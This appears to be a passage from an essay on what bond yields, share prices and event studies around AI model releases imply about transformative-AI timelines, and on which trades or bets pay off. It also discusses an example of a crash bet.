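The table above assumes that everyone is certain and that the change starts at once, but a forecaster with a two-to-six-year timeline expects neither. Suppose investors think growth will either jump to 10% at the end of 2032 or stay at 2% for good. With γ at 1, different probabilities of the jump imply these yields.

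| Chance that growth jumps | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 17% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| 100% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

A 17% chance of economic transformation by December 2032, the estimate given earlier, adds only half a point to the ten-year yield, because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. In this example, a dollar due in ten years is worth 74 cents today if growth stays at 2% and 54 cents if it jumps. With a 17% chance of the jump, the average is 71 cents, which corresponds to a yield of 3.5%. Even if a dollar due in 30 years became worthless in that 17% of cases, the 30-year yield would rise by only 0.6 points.

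The reverse calculation estimates the chance of the jump from bond yields, but it gives very different answers depending on the yields used. Five-year bonds mature before the jump, so the gap between five-year and ten-year yields should reflect what investors expect afterwards. The November yields imply a rate of about 3.0% for the second five years, 0.4 points above the first five, which corresponds to a 7% chance of the jump. The 30-year yield has risen by 1.6 points since the end of 2022, and if AI caused the whole rise, the chance would be about 45%.

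Neither figure is a usable estimate. Lenders usually want extra interest for tying up their money for longer, which pushes the first figure up. The US Federal Reserve has also been fighting inflation, which raises short-term yields and pushes that figure down. The second figure ignores every other reason for the rise, and a jump at the end of 2032 can't explain why five-year bonds already yield 2.58%.

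### What yields did when new models came out

Interest rates depend on so many things that sudden changes in them may be easier to learn from than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines what happened to US government bonds when AI companies released major models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

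Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model, and lasted for about six weeks afterwards.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the median forecast on Metaculus's "first general AI system" question moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around each one. Yields fell significantly only around releases in the first group, so news of faster AI progress seems to have lowered them. Under Chow and colleagues' argument, such news should have raised yields.

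The statistical evidence is moderate. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a movement as large as the one across all 30 releases would occur by chance about 4% of the time when measured over 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 13% of the time when measured over 30. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so their windows overlap. With 30 days on either side, an average trading day that year falls into about four windows, which makes it hard to tell which release moved the price.

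Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, the declines add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

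The paper concludes that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, though the data can't settle what they think it would do. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post about the earlier version on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered its title question with "No". Both readings go a little too far. Bond prices would also respond to AI that made the economy modestly more productive, so a response doesn't show that investors expect anything like an industrial revolution.

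The choice of models also matters. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added models that anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. It is hard to see why the licence would matter so much if bond investors were only updating their AI timelines.

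### How good news about AI could lower yields

One explanation is that AI's gains go to few people. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI automates most human labour. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports that in the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

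This can happen because different people own shares and safe bonds. AI enriches the shareholders, while people who live mainly on wages expect to earn less. The wage earners therefore save more, and bid up the price of safe bonds. Alternatively, AI might enrich people who were already wealthy, who save more of what they get and lend those savings at lower rates.

Chow and colleagues partly anticipated this. They argued that rich investors influence prices most, so their wish to spend more now should dominate. They also thought that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everyone. The first argument is weaker if the rich put most of their wealth in shares and leave bonds to others. The second seems doubtful, since an economy of robots and data centres could grow quickly while many people had little to sell.

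*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, offers a different explanation: growth makes the US government a safer borrower. When incomes rise, tax revenue rises slightly faster, but most spending doesn't. According to official budget figures, when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents.

By one estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's roughly $32 trillion of debt by $1.3 trillion. Yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully accounted for this. The estimate already allows for faster growth raising real interest rates, which roughly halves the gain.

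The main weakness is that Congress could give the extra money away, as it did with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the price of insurance against a US default moved little, though it should fall if investors think the government has become safer. And the estimate is for small gains in productivity, so it is a poor guide to an economy growing 10% a year, where the effect on interest rates could be much larger than the effect on the budget.

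### The rise in yields in 2026

Yields have risen in 2026, which looks better for the original theory. The US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.44% in July and 2.90% in November, the highest at any such auction since 2002, according to aktiencheck's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that real rates account for most of the rise in ten-year yields from February to September, so higher expected inflation doesn't explain the whole rise.

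Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, attributes much of this to AI. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend $7.6 trillion on AI over five years, and a growing view among banks that this investment and higher productivity will keep real rates high. The economist Dario Perkins thinks the talk of permanently higher yields is probably wrong unless workers' share of national income recovers, a condition that fits Maresca's model.

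AI investment probably explains some of the rise, but that is weak evidence for short timelines. Companies borrow for data centres before they know how useful the AI will be, so their borrowing would raise interest rates even if much of the money turned out to be wasted. The rise also has plenty of other causes. A second aktiencheck article, *US-Anleihen* (2026), quotes the strategist Seema Shah, who lists government deficits, the growing supply of bonds and geopolitical uncertainty alongside AI. Inflation is close to 4%, and traders expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates on 9 December.

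Yield movements in November show how hard it is to separate these causes. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November, the day after METR's report on Anthropic, to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). The rise may have been a response to the report, but about half of it had disappeared a week later, although nobody had withdrawn the report.

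Professional forecasters also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower real interest rates. The investment firm PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* suggests that AI may lower them over the medium term, even if it raises growth later. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a similar debate within the Federal Reserve.

Bond prices are fairly good evidence that most investors don't expect an economic boom with widely shared gains, or human extinction, by 2032. But they are too noisy to separate a 17% chance from no chance, because the difference in yield is half a point, and the ordinary 30-year yield moved by a full point between February and October. Investors may also be wrong, and people who expect extinction have little reason to correct the price, since they gain nothing if they are proved right only when it happens. Bond prices are therefore no reason to change the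 17% estimate for economic transformation, though anyone who puts that chance above half should explain why so few investors seem to agree.

### What the trades pay for

A private bet pays when an agreed event happens, while most market trades pay when other investors change their minds. Investors could do that years before AI transforms anything, or never.

**Borrowing long-term at a fixed rate** gives someone betting on short timelines money to spend immediately. Chow and colleagues suggested this for donors who want to fund AI safety work. But the borrower could lose her job to AI without getting rich, and then she would be unable to repay the loan even though she was right about the timeline. The trade has also become more expensive since they suggested it, because the 30-year real yield has doubled, and individuals pay higher rates than the government.

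**Selling long bonds short** means borrowing a bond, selling it, and buying it back later, ideally at a lower price. A 30-year bond yielding 5.37% loses about 13% of its value if yields rise by one point, according to aktiencheck's *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026). Someone who had sold $100,000 of these bonds short would then gain about $13,000, but would lose about $16,500 if yields fell by one point.

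Each year she waits, she owes the lender the bond's interest of $5,370 and might earn about $4,000 on the cash from the sale. The difference comes to about $8,200 over six years, so yields have to rise by roughly 0.6 percentage points before she makes a profit.

In the earlier example, if investors went from thinking a growth jump was 17% likely to thinking it was 50% likely, the 30-year yield would rise by 1.3 points and the short seller would gain about $17,000 before those costs. If they stopped expecting a jump at all, she would lose about $8,000. But ordinary news moves the price just as much. The 30-year yield rose from 4.63% in late February to 5.66% in early October, then fell to 5.23% by 25 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). A short seller could have made or lost thousands of dollars over those months even if nobody learned anything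 new about when transformative AI will arrive.

The trade can also lose money because AI arrives. If Maresca is right, yields fall as AI automates more work, so a trader who predicted the technology correctly would still lose by betting that yields would rise.

The case for buying **AI shares** is mixed. Shares do extremely well in Maresca's model, but in Chow and colleagues' theory the effect is unclear because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $46 now at an interest rate of 8% and $23 at 16%, so if rates rose that much, expected profits would have to double to keep the share price the same. The gains could also go to customers, tax authorities or companies that don't exist yet. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around AI model releases.

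**Options** limit the buyer's loss to the price of the option. An option to buy a share gives its holder the right to buy at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share costs $100, and an option to buy it for $150 within two years costs $10. If AI makes the share worth $400 by then, the option pays $250, and otherwise it usually pays little or nothing. If we ignore the smaller payoffs, the buyer expects to break even if she gives that outcome a 4% chance. If a dollar is worth only a fifth as much to her once AI has arrived, she has to give it a 20% chance for the option to be worth its price.

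An investor who uses share options to bet on transformative AI would have to buy new ones to cover the whole two-to-six-year window, because exchanges rarely list options that run for more than about three years. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, an option that expired in 2029 will have been worthless unless other investors saw it coming and pushed up the share price before the option expired.

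Someone betting on long timelines can take the opposite positions. An inflation-linked 30-year bond gives a real return of about 3.2% a year if held to maturity, and its price rises if interest rates fall before then. Betting against AI shares is riskier. Someone who sells $10,000 of them short has lost $10,000 on paper if they double before they crash, and may have to close the trade before the crash.

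| Trade on a short timeline | When it pays | How she can be right about AI and still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Long fixed-rate loan | At once | AI takes her job and she still owes the money |
| Selling long bonds short | When yields rise | AI's gains go to few people and yields fall |
| AI shares | When investors expect higher profits | Competition, taxes or higher interest rates take the gains |
| Options on AI shares | When the share price rises far enough before expiry | AI arrives after the option expires |
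| Private bet on a stated event | When the event happens | The loser doesn't pay, or money has lost its use |

A large advantage of markets is that someone betting on short timelines may be paid early. If investors become convinced in 2029 that AI will transform the economy in 2032, she can sell her investments and spend the money while it is still useful. She can also bet much larger sums than a friend would accept, and she doesn't have to trust one person to pay. But if AI improves very suddenly, prices may not move until it is too late to use the gains, and exchanges might be closed.

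A private bet tests the claim better than a market position does, because its outcome doesn't depend on oil prices or the Federal Reserve, and everyone can see what each side predicted. Someone who profits from AI shares may have expected transformative AI in 2030, or just a good year for chip sales.

### A crash wouldn't settle the date

Two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus, made a private bet on whether the AI market would crash. People can make this kind of bet without agreeing on what counts as transformative AI, but it is a poor test of timelines because AI companies can fail financially while the technology keeps improving.

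Something similar happened with the internet. The Nasdaq share index lost nearly four-fifths of its value between 2000 and 2002, but internet use kept growing. Investors had correctly expected the internet to be important, but they misjudged how much to pay for its companies and how soon the profits would come.

AI shares could crash for reasons unrelated to the limits of AI. Higher interest rates would make distant profits less valuable, and lenders could refuse to finance more data centres. Competition could also drive the price of AI services so low that customers got nearly all the benefit. A small example came in early November, when investors were moving out of AI shares and into government bonds, according to aktiencheck. At about the same time, METR's report on Anthropic gave them reason to expect faster progress. AI shares were recovering by 1 December.

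Suppose a bet defines a crash as AI shares losing half their value by the end of 2028. Suppose too that the chance of a crash is 30% if AI will be able to do nearly all remote work by December 2032, and 50% if it won't. A crash would then lower the 45% estimate for that milestone to 33%, and no crash would raise it to 53%. Either result should change an onlooker's mind a little, but even a one-in-three chance of reaching the milestone would be a good reason to keep planning for it.

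A crash could also delay the milestone by cutting funding for computing power. In one of the earlier examples, a slowdown in compute at the end of 2028 moved the milestone from December 2030 to the summer of 2033. If a crash caused that slowdown, the long side would win a bet with a 2032 deadline because investors had cut funding, even if the short side had been right about how much computing power AI needed.
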